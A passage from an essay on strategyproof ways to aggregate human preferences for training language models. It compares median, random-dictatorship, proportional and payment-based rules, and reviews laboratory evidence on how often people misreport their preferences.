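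Exaggeration has no effect because the scheme discards the strength of preferences. The participant with weights of 1 and −1 prefers A on the first question by 1 and B on the second by 2. If she reports 10 and −10, the margins become 10 and 20, but her votes stay the same. She can change the result only by voting for a reply she likes less. By contrast, in a model of ordinary RLHF with labelers whose choices vary, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that overstating a preference always helps and overstating it further helps more.

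Random dictatorship is a special case of this scheme. If 70% of participants prefer reply A, the model gives A 70% of the time, which has the same expected effect as drawing a new person for each question. A single model that randomizes its answers can do this, so developers don't need to run a separate model for every participant. Developers have to fix each person's chance of being drawn before the reports arrive, because if submitting more comparisons raised that chance, people would have a reason to submit more.

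### What safe voting cost in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss from people's choices in four areas: which patient should get a kidney, which organisation should receive donated food, which of several language model responses is best, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem. They fitted weights to each participant's choices, then calculated how much less social welfare random dictatorship would produce than a model that maximised it. In the table, the split shows how participants divided on a question, on average, and accuracy is how often the fitted weights predicted choices not used to fit them.

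| Choices | Average split | Welfare lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 83–17 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 80–20 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 76–24 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 70–30 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss grows as agreement falls, but it isn't close to the theoretical worst in any of the four cases. The trolley figure is the least reliable. Its weights are rough estimates, with 60% accuracy where guessing would give 50%, so some of the apparent disagreement may be error. The food data came from only 19 people.

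These losses are relative to a welfare-maximising model with honest reports. Participants had no reason to lie, so the tests do not show how much welfare that model would lose once people started exaggerating. A designer needs to compare the two losses, as with the mean and the median.

The losses also apply only to random dictatorship. Majority voting on each question is just as safe from lies and may well lose less. If everyone cares equally about a question that splits the group 80–20, a majority vote always picks the better reply, while random dictatorship picks it 80% of the time and so loses 40% of the possible gain over a coin toss. But if the 20% care far more than the 80%, a majority vote always picks the worse reply, while random dictatorship still picks the better one 20% of the time.

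Welfare maximisation, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship would each have left some participants in the language model data worse off than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a version that prevents this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of utility. But this version brings back the incentive to overstate harm, because max-min alignment is a special case of it.

The proof of strategyproofness takes the reported weights as given, so it does not cover errors in estimating them. Such errors can restore a reason to lie, as the medicines example shows. The member who wants referral for medicines also wants it for two of the five context topics. Applying the earlier formula to her answers alone would give a 42% chance that she wants referral for medicines, so the scheme would count her vote as one for direct answers. She could correct this mistake by claiming to want referral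 on all five topics. She would still have only one vote on medicines, so she could gain much less than when her answers fed into a prediction for the whole group. Letting participants see and correct their predicted votes would remove much of this incentive to lie.

### Truthful reporting in The Alignment Game

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) claims that honesty is safe in a very different kind of scheme, where models learn from their own filtered outputs over many generations. In each round, a company (the Owner) selects outputs it likes and trains the next model on them. Users (the Public) then upvote and share some of that model's outputs, and their selections join the data for the next round. Both select by the Bradley-Terry formula, so outputs they value more are more likely to survive. The theorem states that neither side can ever gain by misreporting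 its preferences.

The result follows from the paper's account of what happens in the long run. If the two sides share any favourite outputs, only those survive. Otherwise, the survivors are the Owner's favourites that the Public likes best. The Owner always gets a favourite by being honest, and the Public always gets the best of what the Owner allows. Honesty is safe because the Owner is a dictator, and the Public's preferences matter only when the Owner is indifferent.

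The process may not give the Owner this power. When each side selects from a large pool, its selection multiplies an output's share by a factor proportional to exp(reward). If both selections carry over to the next round, the factors multiply, and the output with the highest sum of rewards should eventually make up nearly all of the pool. Suppose output X is worth 1 to the Owner and 0 to the Public, and output Y is worth 0 to the Owner and 0.8 to the Public. X wins if both sides are honest, but Y wins if the Public acts as if Y were worth 2.

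Falahati and colleagues used GPT-2 to test the case of opposed preferences, with an Owner who wanted shorter sentences than the Public. The sentences settled at around four words. This result fits the theorem if the Owner wanted three to four words, as in one description of the test, but not if the Owner wanted one to three, as in another.

Even if the long-run result is right, other assumptions limit the theorem. Each new model must reproduce the selected data perfectly, and preferences must never change. Only the final outcome counts, so the theorem does not cover a group that wants to influence a chatbot for a few months before an election. Most importantly for a scheme with many participants, the Public is a single player with one set of preferences, so the theorem does not address whether some users could gain at the expense of others by coordinating their upvotes.

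### Matching the rule to the decision

Few rules improve on the median for choosing a single setting on a scale. For a scheme with only a few context examples, a majority vote on the questions the system will actually face is probably the safest choice, because it doesn't require estimating anyone's weights. The pessimistic median is better suited to a small number of labelers who each make thousands of comparisons.

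| Rule | Assumption | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | One quantity, single-peaked preferences | Nobody gains by lying alone, and no group can lie to every member's benefit | Can ignore almost half the participants |
| Median with fixed points | Same as the median | Same as the median | Outcome depends on where the designer puts the fixed points |
| Normalised median | One participant is the median in every category | Nobody gains by lying if the others are honest | No protection when the assumption fails, which the designer cannot rule out in advance |
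| Pessimistic median of MLEs | The system can adjust each feature independently | Limits one labeler's gain, with a bound that tightens as comparisons increase | Many comparisons per labeler; can neglect a minority with strong preferences |
| Random dictatorship | None for honesty; no negative utilities for the 1/k floor | Nobody gains by lying alone | Misses compromises; lost 16% to 42% of welfare in four datasets |
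| Majority vote on each question | Preferences on one question do not depend on the others; correct record of each person's votes | Nobody gains by lying alone | Ignores how strongly people care |
| Repeated selection by Owner and Public | Two players with fixed preferences; the Owner's selection always prevails | Neither player gains in the long run | The Owner decides; no protection within the Public |

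## Limiting or charging for a group's influence

A designer who cannot meet the conditions for a strategyproof rule can still reduce the damage misreporting does or how much a group gains from it. One way is to stop small changes in the reports from having large effects on the system.

### Sharing answers in proportion to support

Suppose 50.1% of labelers prefer Answer A and 49.9% prefer Answer B. Pooled RLHF gives A a slightly higher score, so the model learns to always give A unless developers hold it close to its original behaviour. If 0.2% of labelers switched from A to B, it would always give B. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that the same jump occurs in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that looks for behaviour no alternative can beat in a head-to-head vote.

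They propose that the model should give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first. Their standard, population-proportional alignment, requires every answer's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of people who like it best. Random dictatorship meets the standard perfectly, with a fraction of 1, but developers cannot compute it from pooled comparisons. Kim and colleagues show why with two populations:

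| | Rankings | Random dictatorship gives |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | One third each: A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B | A, B and C a third of the time each |
| Population 2 | Two thirds: A, B, C; one third: C, B, A | A two thirds of the time, C one third, B never |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. A method that uses only these pooled percentages cannot tell the populations apart, but a developer who records each person's full ranking can.

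Pooled comparisons put an upper limit on the size of each group. People whose favourite is A choose it in every comparison where it appears, so their share of the population cannot exceed A's lowest win rate against any other answer. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for every answer and make each answer's probability proportional to its limit. In the example, the limits are 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C, so the model gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. These probabilities don't exactly match the group shares in either population, but every group gets at least 75% of its proportional share. Developers can calculate this guaranteed minimum from the data as 1 divided by the sum of the limits.

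Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pooled comparisons can promise more than 2/M of a proportional share for every population, where M is the number of answers. Their proof uses a case in which every comparison splits evenly. With ten answers, half the population might rank A first and the other half rank it last, but the data would give no reason to treat A differently from the rest. A method that treats all ten alike gives A 10% of the time, a fifth of its proportional share of 50%.

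### How much a group can still gain

Kim and colleagues also set a standard for manipulation, which they call population-bounded manipulability. They treat everyone with the same favourite answer as a group. However the group changes its reports, a rule that meets the standard keeps

probability of the group's favourite ≤ γ1 × the group's share + γ2

where γ1 is above zero and γ1 + γ2 = 1. If γ1 were 0.9, a group with 20% of the population could get its favourite at most 28% of the time. For their own method, Kim and colleagues prove the bound only with γ1 = 0.5, which allows the same group up to 60%. They also give a tighter limit for each group, u / (u + 1 − share), where u is the upper limit on the group's size from the pooled comparisons.

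In one of their examples, 30% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The 45% group can try lying by ranking A last, a familiar tactic under Borda voting. The table compares the effect of this lie under the two methods.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count, everyone honest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Borda count, B's supporters rank A last | 0% | 100% | 0% |
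| Proportional method, everyone honest | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Proportional method, B's supporters rank A last | 30% | 45% | 25% |

Under the proportional method, the lie raises B's probability by 9 points, to exactly the group's share of the population. It also makes C, the group's least favourite answer, more likely. With B worth 1 to the group and C worth 0, the lie benefits the group only if A is worth less than about 0.64. Kim and colleagues ignore this drawback because they measure a group's utility only by how often it gets its favourite answer.

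Strategyproofness rules out gains from misreporting only for people acting alone. Kim and colleagues' standard allows some gain but limits the final probability that a whole group can secure for its preferred answer. That probability can be high even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose five groups of equal size have different favourites, and four of them rank the fifth group's favourite second. With honest reports, the proportional method gives that answer 50% of the time. I think this is an advantage, because the answer is a widely acceptable compromise that random dictatorship would give only 20% of the time.

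The bound does not cover groups with different favourites who coordinate their reports. It also does not protect against extra accounts, which inflate the group's apparent share.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Pooled RLHF recommended films that people preferred to a random pick 78% of the time, but it never recommended some groups' favourites. The proportional method's rate was 60%, but every group got at least 49% of its proportional share. Developers can adjust the method to favour answers with higher limits, which raises the rate to 78% but gives up proportionality. When one group misreported strategically, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under an intermediate version of the proportional method.

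The results with language models were weaker. In a test with ten colours as possible answers, the worst-served group got only 9% of its proportional share, compared with almost nothing under direct preference optimization. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 62% of the time, against 86% for direct preference optimization. In another test, GPT-4.1 wrote answers for two simulated groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. The worse-served group got 50% of its share instead of 38% when the groups differed over friendliness, but only 14% instead of 13% when they differed over how expert the answers should be. Kim and colleagues did not test manipulation in these experiments.

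Proportional answers suit a film recommender, which can suggest different films on different days, better than a medical chatbot, which would treat people inconsistently if it referred only some of those with the same symptoms. The method also gives some probability to almost any answer that has supporters, so developers would need to remove dangerous answers first.

### Charging groups for their influence

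A company that fine-tunes one model for several paying customers can use prices instead. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, give the examples of departments in a company and hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group reports how many members it has and how much they value each possible answer. The company then trains the model to maximise

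sum over groups of (reported size × average value of the model's answers to a member) − penalty for moving away from the original model

A group can gain by overstating its size. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can also gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other groups report, if it likes some answers more than others and places at least some value on all of them. The company rescales each group's values, for example so that the highest is 1, so a group gains nothing by multiplying them all by ten. But the group can still claim that its least favourite answer is worthless.

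Suppose two one-person groups share a model that starts out giving answers A and B equally often. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.4, and the second has the reverse values. If both report honestly, the model stays at 50–50 and each group's utility is 0.70. If the first reports 0 for B, the model gives A about 60% of the time under a standard penalty with a weight of 1. The first group's utility rises to 0.76 and the second's falls to 0.64. Sun and colleagues show that a profitable lie usually exists even when a group's lowest value is already 0.

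They remove the incentive with a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, adapted to include the penalty. Each group pays

what the others would get from a model trained without this group − what the others get from the actual model

In a small example without the penalty, three clinics choose between a model that gives detailed answers and one that gives brief ones.

| | Staff | Detailed, per person | Brief, per person | Detailed, total | Brief, total |
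|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 10 | $5 | $2 | $50 | $20 |
| Clinic 2 | 20 | $3 | $4 | $60 | $80 |
| Clinic 3 | 10 | $1 | $3 | $10 | $30 |
| All | 40 | | | $120 | $130 |

If all the clinics report honestly, the company picks the brief model. Clinic 1 pays nothing, because the other two clinics would have got the same model without it. If Clinic 1 claims to have 14 staff, the reported totals become $140 for the detailed model and $138 for the brief one, and the company picks the detailed model.

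| | Clinic 1 reports 10 staff | Clinic 1 reports 14 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Model chosen | Brief | Detailed |
| True value to Clinic 1 | $20 | $50 |
| Value to the other two clinics | $110 | $70 |
| Clinic 1's payment | $0 | $40 |
| Clinic 1's value after payment | $20 | $10 |

The lie would have gained Clinic 1 $30 without the payment, but the payment leaves it $10 worse off, which is also how much the lie reduces the three clinics' total value. In general, a group that has paid is left with the total value to everyone, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. It therefore does best by reporting honestly, so that the company maximises the true total.

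Like the original payment, this version is open to collusion. When everyone is honest, Clinics 2 and 3 each pay $10 because the company would have picked the detailed model if either had been left out. If each overstates the value of the brief model by $20, the company would pick that model even without one of them, so both get the same model and pay nothing.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for common forms of the penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from theirs only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. A company could therefore give Clinic 1 a discount based on what Clinics 2 and 3 reported, but not one based on Clinic 1's claimed size. The rule is also fairly robust to measurement error. If the company's estimates of a group's values are off by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. With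 an error of 0.02, a group of ten could gain at most 0.4 in total, on a scale where 1 is the most one person can get from an answer.

Sun and colleagues tested the payment on Llama 2 with two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humorous ones. A second test used groups that wanted faithful summaries and high-quality summaries. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but once the researchers subtracted the payment, honest reporting was best in every case. They tried only two simple kinds of lie and did not search for the best possible one. The company also chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

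### When charging is impractical or unacceptable

To calculate the payments, the company must do one extra training run for each group, to find out what the others would have got without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can use versions of the model saved during the main run, but a group's report influences those versions, so honesty may no longer be optimal. It can also stop the extra runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but may leave the company owing money to a group. Either way, the payments may not cover the cost of training. The three clinics, for example, pay $20 in total when they are honest.

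Charging also does not work with every training objective. The payment works because the company maximises a sum and can subtract one group's part from it. Sun and colleagues note that the payment does not extend to max-min training, so a company cannot use it to deter the exaggerated complaints that max-min training rewards.

The deeper problem is that the scheme measures how much people care by how much they would pay. Clinic 1's $5 may reflect a larger budget rather than a greater need. In the college chatbot example, well-off customers could outbid the low-income students who needed to hear about the grant. Charging for influence over a public chatbot's answers about elections would amount to selling votes. The payment also doesn't account for harm to people who use or are affected by the model but did not take part. I think charging is defensible mainly between organisations that already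 share the cost of a model and have similar means, which is close to the setting Sun and colleagues had in mind.

Charging for influence suits paid labelers especially badly, since a company hires them to give their opinions and would then have to bill them when those opinions have an effect. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that billing is complicated and that most payment schemes assume people report only once. They propose adjusting each labeler's influence based on their record.

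### Influence that labelers earn

In Hao and Duan's scheme, each labeler reports the probability that the first of two answers is the better one. The system averages the reports, counting some labelers more than others. Once it learns which answer was better, it updates every labeler's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 otherwise. The step size α controls how quickly a bad record reduces a labeler's influence.

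Squared error matters because many reasonable-looking rules reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give the example of a rule that assigns full weight to a report within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight to one within 0.5, and none otherwise. A labeler who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 0.6, but 0.6 if she reports 0.8. Under the squared-error rule, her expected error is 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.28 if she reports 0.8, so she loses less weight by reporting honestly.

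Rewarding agreement with the majority does not work either. Hao and Duan show that when a system infers labelers' reliability from how well their reports agree, labelers can gain influence by copying the majority. Using the median report can also fail if labelers want the system to use their own report, whatever it is. In the 2024 model, they all converge on a common value, which may be nobody's real view. The earlier proof that nobody gains by misreporting under the median does not cover this case, because it assumes that people care about the outcome.

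Hao and Duan's proof also assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible over time but do not care what the model does with it. The proof does not cover a labeler who does care, and who could build up a good record and then lie about the question that matters to her. With five labelers, 500 rounds and 20 questions per round, the recommended α is about 0.053, and one completely false answer reduces her weight by at most 0.3%. In a simulation with these numbers, the most accurate labeler ended up with more than 90% of the total weight, so one lie from that labeler would almost decide the label.

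The scheme also needs time to find the best labeler. Hao and Duan prove that its average squared error exceeds that labeler's by at most 3√(ln N / 2T), where N is the number of labelers and T is the number of rounds. With five labelers, the bound is 0.12 after 500 rounds but 0.60 after 20. The 20-round bound is too loose to be useful, since a labeler who answers 50% to everything has a squared error of only 0.25.

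### Why a record of accuracy suits facts better than tastes

The 2024 paper applies the scheme to summaries of Reddit posts and assumes that customers' experience reveals which summary was better. Its experiment used randomly generated preferences and outcomes. The 2026 version is limited to questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a road was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m. Labelers report what they can see, and road sensors later provide the answer. If the check is wrong with probability ε, a labeler's best report differs from her honest one by at most ε.

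On matters of taste, the same rule would penalize people for holding a minority preference. Suppose 60% of customers prefer direct answers and 40% prefer cautious ones, and the system treats each customer's choice as the correct outcome. A labeler who always reports her own preference for direct answers has an average squared error of 0.4, while one who always reports a preference for cautious answers has 0.6. With α at 0.053, the second labeler's weight after 500 rounds is about 0.4% of the first's, although 40% of customers share her preference. She could keep her influence by always reporting a 60% chance that the customer prefers direct answers, but then she would be predicting customers' preferences instead of giving her own.

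Whether this matters depends on why a developer asks people for their views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three roles for labelers, who can extend the developers' own judgment, provide evidence, or have the authority to decide. It places InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, largely in the first category. InstructGPT's developers tended to reject labelers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That is a sensible test of whether someone can apply the developers' standards, but if the labelers were supposed to set the standards, it would remove the people who disagreed.

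### Scoring reports against other people's

When nobody can check the answer, a developer can use peer prediction, which scores each report by comparing it with other people's. Paying only for agreement would encourage labelers to guess the popular answer, so researchers have designed payments that depend on more than a match.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, design a payment that combines a bonus with a penalty for comparisons in which each person judges a single pair. For example, a labeler who says that A beats B could earn $1 if a second labeler says that a third answer, C, beats B, and lose $1 if another labeler says that C beats A. If A really is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. Suppose she expects C to beat B 70% of the time and to beat A 40% of the time. She then expects to earn $0.30 by choosing A. If she chooses B, the bonus and penalty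 are swapped, and she expects to lose $0.30.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and gives participants a higher payoff than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. They assume that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as either of the other two majorities. Groups with sharply different tastes may not meet this condition.

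The incentive also depends on labelers treating their own judgment as a clue to what others think. This is reasonable for a question of fact, because everyone observes the same thing. But a labeler who prefers B may already know that most people prefer A. If she expects the same 70% and 40%, an honest answer loses her $0.30 and a false one earns her $0.30. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls the usual assumption that everyone starts with the same beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can compensate for differing initial beliefs.

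*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004 for subjective questions. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, then earn a reward if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If 40% of people prefer B but the group predicted 30%, choosing B earns a reward even though it is the minority view. The method relies on people sharing the same starting beliefs.

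Another version, described in the Stanford chapter, pays each person according to how much information her reports carry about another person's reports. It does not penalise minority tastes as such, because someone who consistently disagrees with the majority is as informative as someone who consistently agrees. For the same reason, a labeler who reverses all her answers earns as much as an honest one, so the payment discourages careless answers more reliably than deliberate reversals. The chapter adds that complicated payments can confuse people, and that developers often do better with simpler checks, such as mixing in questions whose answers they already know. A strategic labeler can pass those checks and still misreport her preferences on the other questions.

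Any of these payments must also be worth more to a labeler than changing the model's behaviour. A few cents may be enough in pooled training, but probably not in a scheme with only five context examples.

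## Estimating how many people will misreport

Economists have mostly used laboratory experiments to estimate how many people misreport when they can gain from it. They assign each participant a preference and pay her more the closer the result comes to it, so they can check whether each report is sincere, meaning that it matches the assigned preference. Not every insincere report is a misreport, because people sometimes depart from their assigned preference with no hope of changing the outcome.

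### Dividing a budget among three projects

Puppe and Rollmann compared the mean with the normalised median, which scales the median for each project so that the total fits the budget. Their 120 participants, mainly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, worked in groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant had an ideal division and earned 200 points if the result matched it exactly, but only 64 if the differences across the three projects added up to 10.

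Half the groups used one rule and half used the other. Each group played eight rounds for each of three sets of ideal divisions. Participants knew only their own ideal in five of those rounds and knew everyone's in the other three. The rounds produced 2,880 reports in total.

| | Mean | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere reports | 6% | 19% |
| Results that matched what fully honest reports would give | 0% | 14% |
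| Efficient results in rounds with full information | 65% | 89% |
| Average payoff per round, in points | 33 | 39 |

A result is efficient if no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

Under the mean, most people learned that sincere reports were not in their interest, but many did not find the best alternative. In the rounds without information, 21% of reports were sincere at first and only 2% by the fifth round. The best report was usually to give everything to one project. About 36% of reports matched the predicted equilibrium exactly, and 49% came close. The share was only 11% for a set of ideal divisions in which some participants had to back a project other than the obvious one.

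Under the normalised median, the share of sincere reports was low and tended to fall over time. In two of the four sets of ideal divisions that Puppe and Rollmann used, one participant could have got exactly her ideal by lying, but nobody found the lie. The higher payoffs under this rule may be partly due to the pay formula, which heavily rewards exact matches. When Puppe and Rollmann measured plain distance from the participants' ideals, the median still did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

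### Why a safe rule did not produce honest reports

Under a median, most participants can exaggerate without changing the result. Among the five chatbot users with ideal points of 5, 30, 35, 38 and 42, the median is still 35 if the two lowest report 0 and the two highest report 100, so exaggerating neither helps nor hurts them. More than 40% of the reports under Puppe and Rollmann's median rule were of this kind. They were insincere, but no other report would have been better for the participant if everyone else was honest.

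Participants seem to have noticed when their report mattered. In the rounds with full information, 42% of those in the deciding position reported sincerely, compared with 19% of the rest. Some participants said they had misreported to irritate the others. About 40% of all reports under this rule were not the best response to honest reports, so many participants also either made mistakes or expected the others to lie.

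People also misreported under a plain median, where honesty is always a best strategy. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, gave 84 students positions on a scale from 0 to 20 and let the median report in each group of 21 set the result. Only 20% of reports were sincere, and the share did not rise over 25 rounds. More than 70% were either sincere or on the same side of the previous result as the participant's own position. Such reports rarely hurt the person who makes them, so the results gave participants little reason to stop exaggerating.

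A strategyproof rule therefore protects the outcome better than the accuracy of the reports. If a developer also used the reports as context examples, the reports could suggest a split that does not exist, as reports made under the mean can.

### How people learn to exaggerate under an average

De Sinopoli and colleagues ran the same game with 168 other students, using the average instead of the median. When participants knew how positions were distributed, 44% of reports were at the end of the scale on the participant's own side, and 9% were sincere. The results were similar when participants did not know the distribution.

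However, participants needed to see results. In the opening rounds, which gave no feedback, only about a quarter of reports were at the end of the scale. In the version without information about positions, the share rose from 30% to 51% during the first five rounds with feedback. It fell when participants received new positions, so part of what they had learned applied only to the position they held at the time.

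Some people exaggerated much more than others. Participants with positions near either end of the scale chose an endpoint in 58% of their reports, compared with 23% for those near the centre. Participants who had studied game theory exaggerated more often, and women did so less often than men.

### What participants know about one another

Information about other people matters more when the best lie depends on which options are close rivals. In *Information and strategic voting*, Tyszler and Schram (2015) had 288 students vote in groups of 12. Each group held 40 elections with three options, and the option with the most votes won. A participant earned 10 points if her first choice won, either 3 or 8 if her second choice won, and 1 if her last choice won. The table shows how often participants voted for their second choice.

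| | Second choice worth 3 | Second choice worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know only their own preferences | 5% | 19% |
| Participants know how many people hold each preference | 17% | 25% |

Information more than tripled strategic voting when the second choice was worth little. The smaller increase in the other column was not statistically significant. With information, supporters of the least popular option voted for their second choice more often than for their first, while supporters of the leading option almost never voted for their second choice. A designer who publishes a poll before collecting reports should expect misreporting mainly from people whose favourite is losing.

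Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied the Borda count, the rule that pooled RLHF resembles. In their experiment, each member of a three-person committee ranked four options, giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. One member knew what the other two preferred. If everyone ranked honestly, her second choice, B, would beat her favourite, A, by 10 points to 9. She could make A win by ranking B last, which would reduce B's score to 8.

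Only 11% to 17% of the informed members tried a lie that would have made A win. The rate rose to between 50% and 52% when the informed member also saw the others' actual votes before choosing her own. The lie is risky without that knowledge because it leaves her third choice only one point behind A, so an unexpected vote could make her third choice win.

Among members who knew the others' preferences but not their votes, 47% misreported in the opposite direction by ranking B first, which raised B's lead from one point to three. Kube and Puppe concluded that these members were trying to secure an acceptable result rather than to agree with the group, because they did not see similar behaviour when members knew the actual votes. An auditor who counted only attempts to elect a favourite would have missed these misreports.

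About a quarter of the members who knew only their own preferences were also insincere. Kube and Puppe suspected that these members were trying to stop an informed member from manipulating the vote, so they ran the experiment again with 96 new participants and gave nobody extra information. Roughly a quarter were still insincere. Several of their questionnaire answers suggested that they felt they should do more than state their preferences because they had come to take part in an experiment. A designer who finds that 25% of reports are insincere therefore can't assume that 25% of participants are strategic.

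Misreporting rose from 11–17% to 50–52% solely because one person could see the other votes before voting. These results support collecting all reports before showing anyone the totals.

### Whether complexity deters misreporting

Supporters of instant runoff, which eliminates options round by round, often argue that people vote honestly under it because it is too complicated to manipulate. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, tested this claim by comparing instant runoff with the Borda count. Each participant saw the ballots of three computerised voters and then submitted a ranking of three or four candidates. Participants first had to pass a test on the rules, so confusion about the rules does not explain the results.

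In one election, the participant preferred A to B and B to C. Of the other three ballots, two ranked the candidates B, A, C, and one ranked them C, A, B. Under instant runoff, an honest ballot gave A a 25% chance of winning, and no other ranking did better. Under the Borda count, an honest ballot produced a tie between A and B, but ranking B last made A win outright.

Participants found the best ballot less often under instant runoff, so complexity did make strategic voting harder. But it did little to encourage honest voting, since only a few ballots were sincere. More often, participants used a rule of thumb, such as swapping their first two choices. They also earned less than under the Borda count and did not improve with practice. They would have earned more under instant runoff if they had submitted the ballots they chose for the Borda count.

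Complexity may also give more influence to people who handle it better. Participants with a graduate degree were better at finding the best ballot under instant runoff. Under the Borda count, which is easier to learn, participants found the best ballot more often as they gained experience.

Software could remove much of the protection that complexity still provides. In *Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees*, Bitan, Gal and colleagues recruited 335 people online to play a game in which committees of three ranked four areas of public spending over five rounds. The result was the ranking that best matched the majority's view on each pair of areas. People moved away from honest rankings over time, but they did so erratically and gained nothing, even though they had a tool for checking the effects of different votes. A simple program that chose the best reply to the other members' previous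 votes did better. Participants can now ask a chatbot to do the same calculation, so I would not rely on complexity to deter anyone who cares about the result.

### Votes outside the laboratory

Misreporting was much rarer when students voted on real donations. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students to divide money between a bicycle workshop and a garden on their campus. Each group of 17 had €100 to allocate. Half the groups used the mean of the votes and half used the median. In total, 140 students voted. Afterwards, 5 of the 74 who voted under the mean (7%) and 6 of the 66 who voted under the median (9%) said they had not voted for the division they wanted.

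People may be reluctant to admit to lying, but their votes also suggest that few of them lied. Only about a fifth of the votes were within €1 of either end of the scale, and votes under the two rules did not differ significantly. Puppe and Rollmann had expected more extreme votes under the mean, which rewards them. With only 140 voters, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected one as large as the effect in the laboratory.

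Several things could explain the gap between the two settings. The campus voters earned nothing from the result, voted only once and did not know what the others wanted. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because even in their first round, only 21% of the laboratory participants under the mean were sincere. The campus voters also had real opinions about the projects, and some people may be less willing to misstate their own opinion than one an experimenter assigned them.

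Researchers seldom know voters' true rankings, so they can't easily estimate what share of voters misreport in political elections. Tyszler and Schram cite evidence that strategic voting is substantial in national elections. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, 50% of the members who saw the other votes voted strategically. They treat this as an upper limit because they expect strategic voting to be less common in real elections, which are more complicated and in which most voters have had little practice. That limit may be reasonable for lies that take some calculation, but it may not hold when reports are averaged, because the obvious exaggeration is then also the best one. Dellis and Kröger cite evidence that wealthier voters are better at voting strategically, so the people who misreport are unlikely to be a random sample of the electorate.

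A one-off public survey about a chatbot's behaviour resembles the campus vote. A small group that repeatedly adjusts a model they all use is closer to the laboratory, because the members have a stake in the result and can watch how the model responds.

### Steering a system that learns from behaviour

People also misreport to systems that adapt to them individually. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen and colleagues (2024) built a music player and varied what they told users about its recommendation algorithm and how users' actions would affect later results. They concluded from this experiment and a survey that strategic behaviour is common. Nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically in everyday life, and some said they ignored things they liked so that a service would not recommend too much of the same.

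These users misreport because the system infers more from their behaviour than they intend, not because they are competing with a group for control of the result. For example, someone who plays one sad song may not want the system to recommend sad songs for a week. Honest reporting is therefore a safe assumption for an individual only when the system interprets that person's reports as intended.

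Misreporting can even make a system serve its user better. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to start an item but impulsively how long to stay with it. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but finds a favourite singer hard to turn off, so an algorithm that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer.

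Suppose she always accepts calm songs and listens for 20 minutes on average, but listens for 30 minutes on average when she accepts the singer's songs. The algorithm gets more listening time from recommending calm music only if she accepts the singer less than two thirds of the time, because 30 × 2/3 = 20. To get better recommendations later, she has to refuse songs she would enjoy now. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead, and that users who are too short-sighted will end up serving the algorithm's goal instead of their own. In his model, even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes it much easier for users to steer the algorithm.

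The model is theoretical, but it suggests a remedy for some misreporting. If a chatbot learns from how long people talk to it, a "this was not useful" button may let people correct it more directly than by cutting conversations short.

### Telling strategy from unsettled preferences

Inconsistent reports need not be strategic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes three such cases. Labelers may construct a preference on the spot, using whatever considerations seem relevant. They may have no preference at all (a non-attitude). Or they may respond to features that a model should not learn from, such as the wording of a question or the order of the answers.

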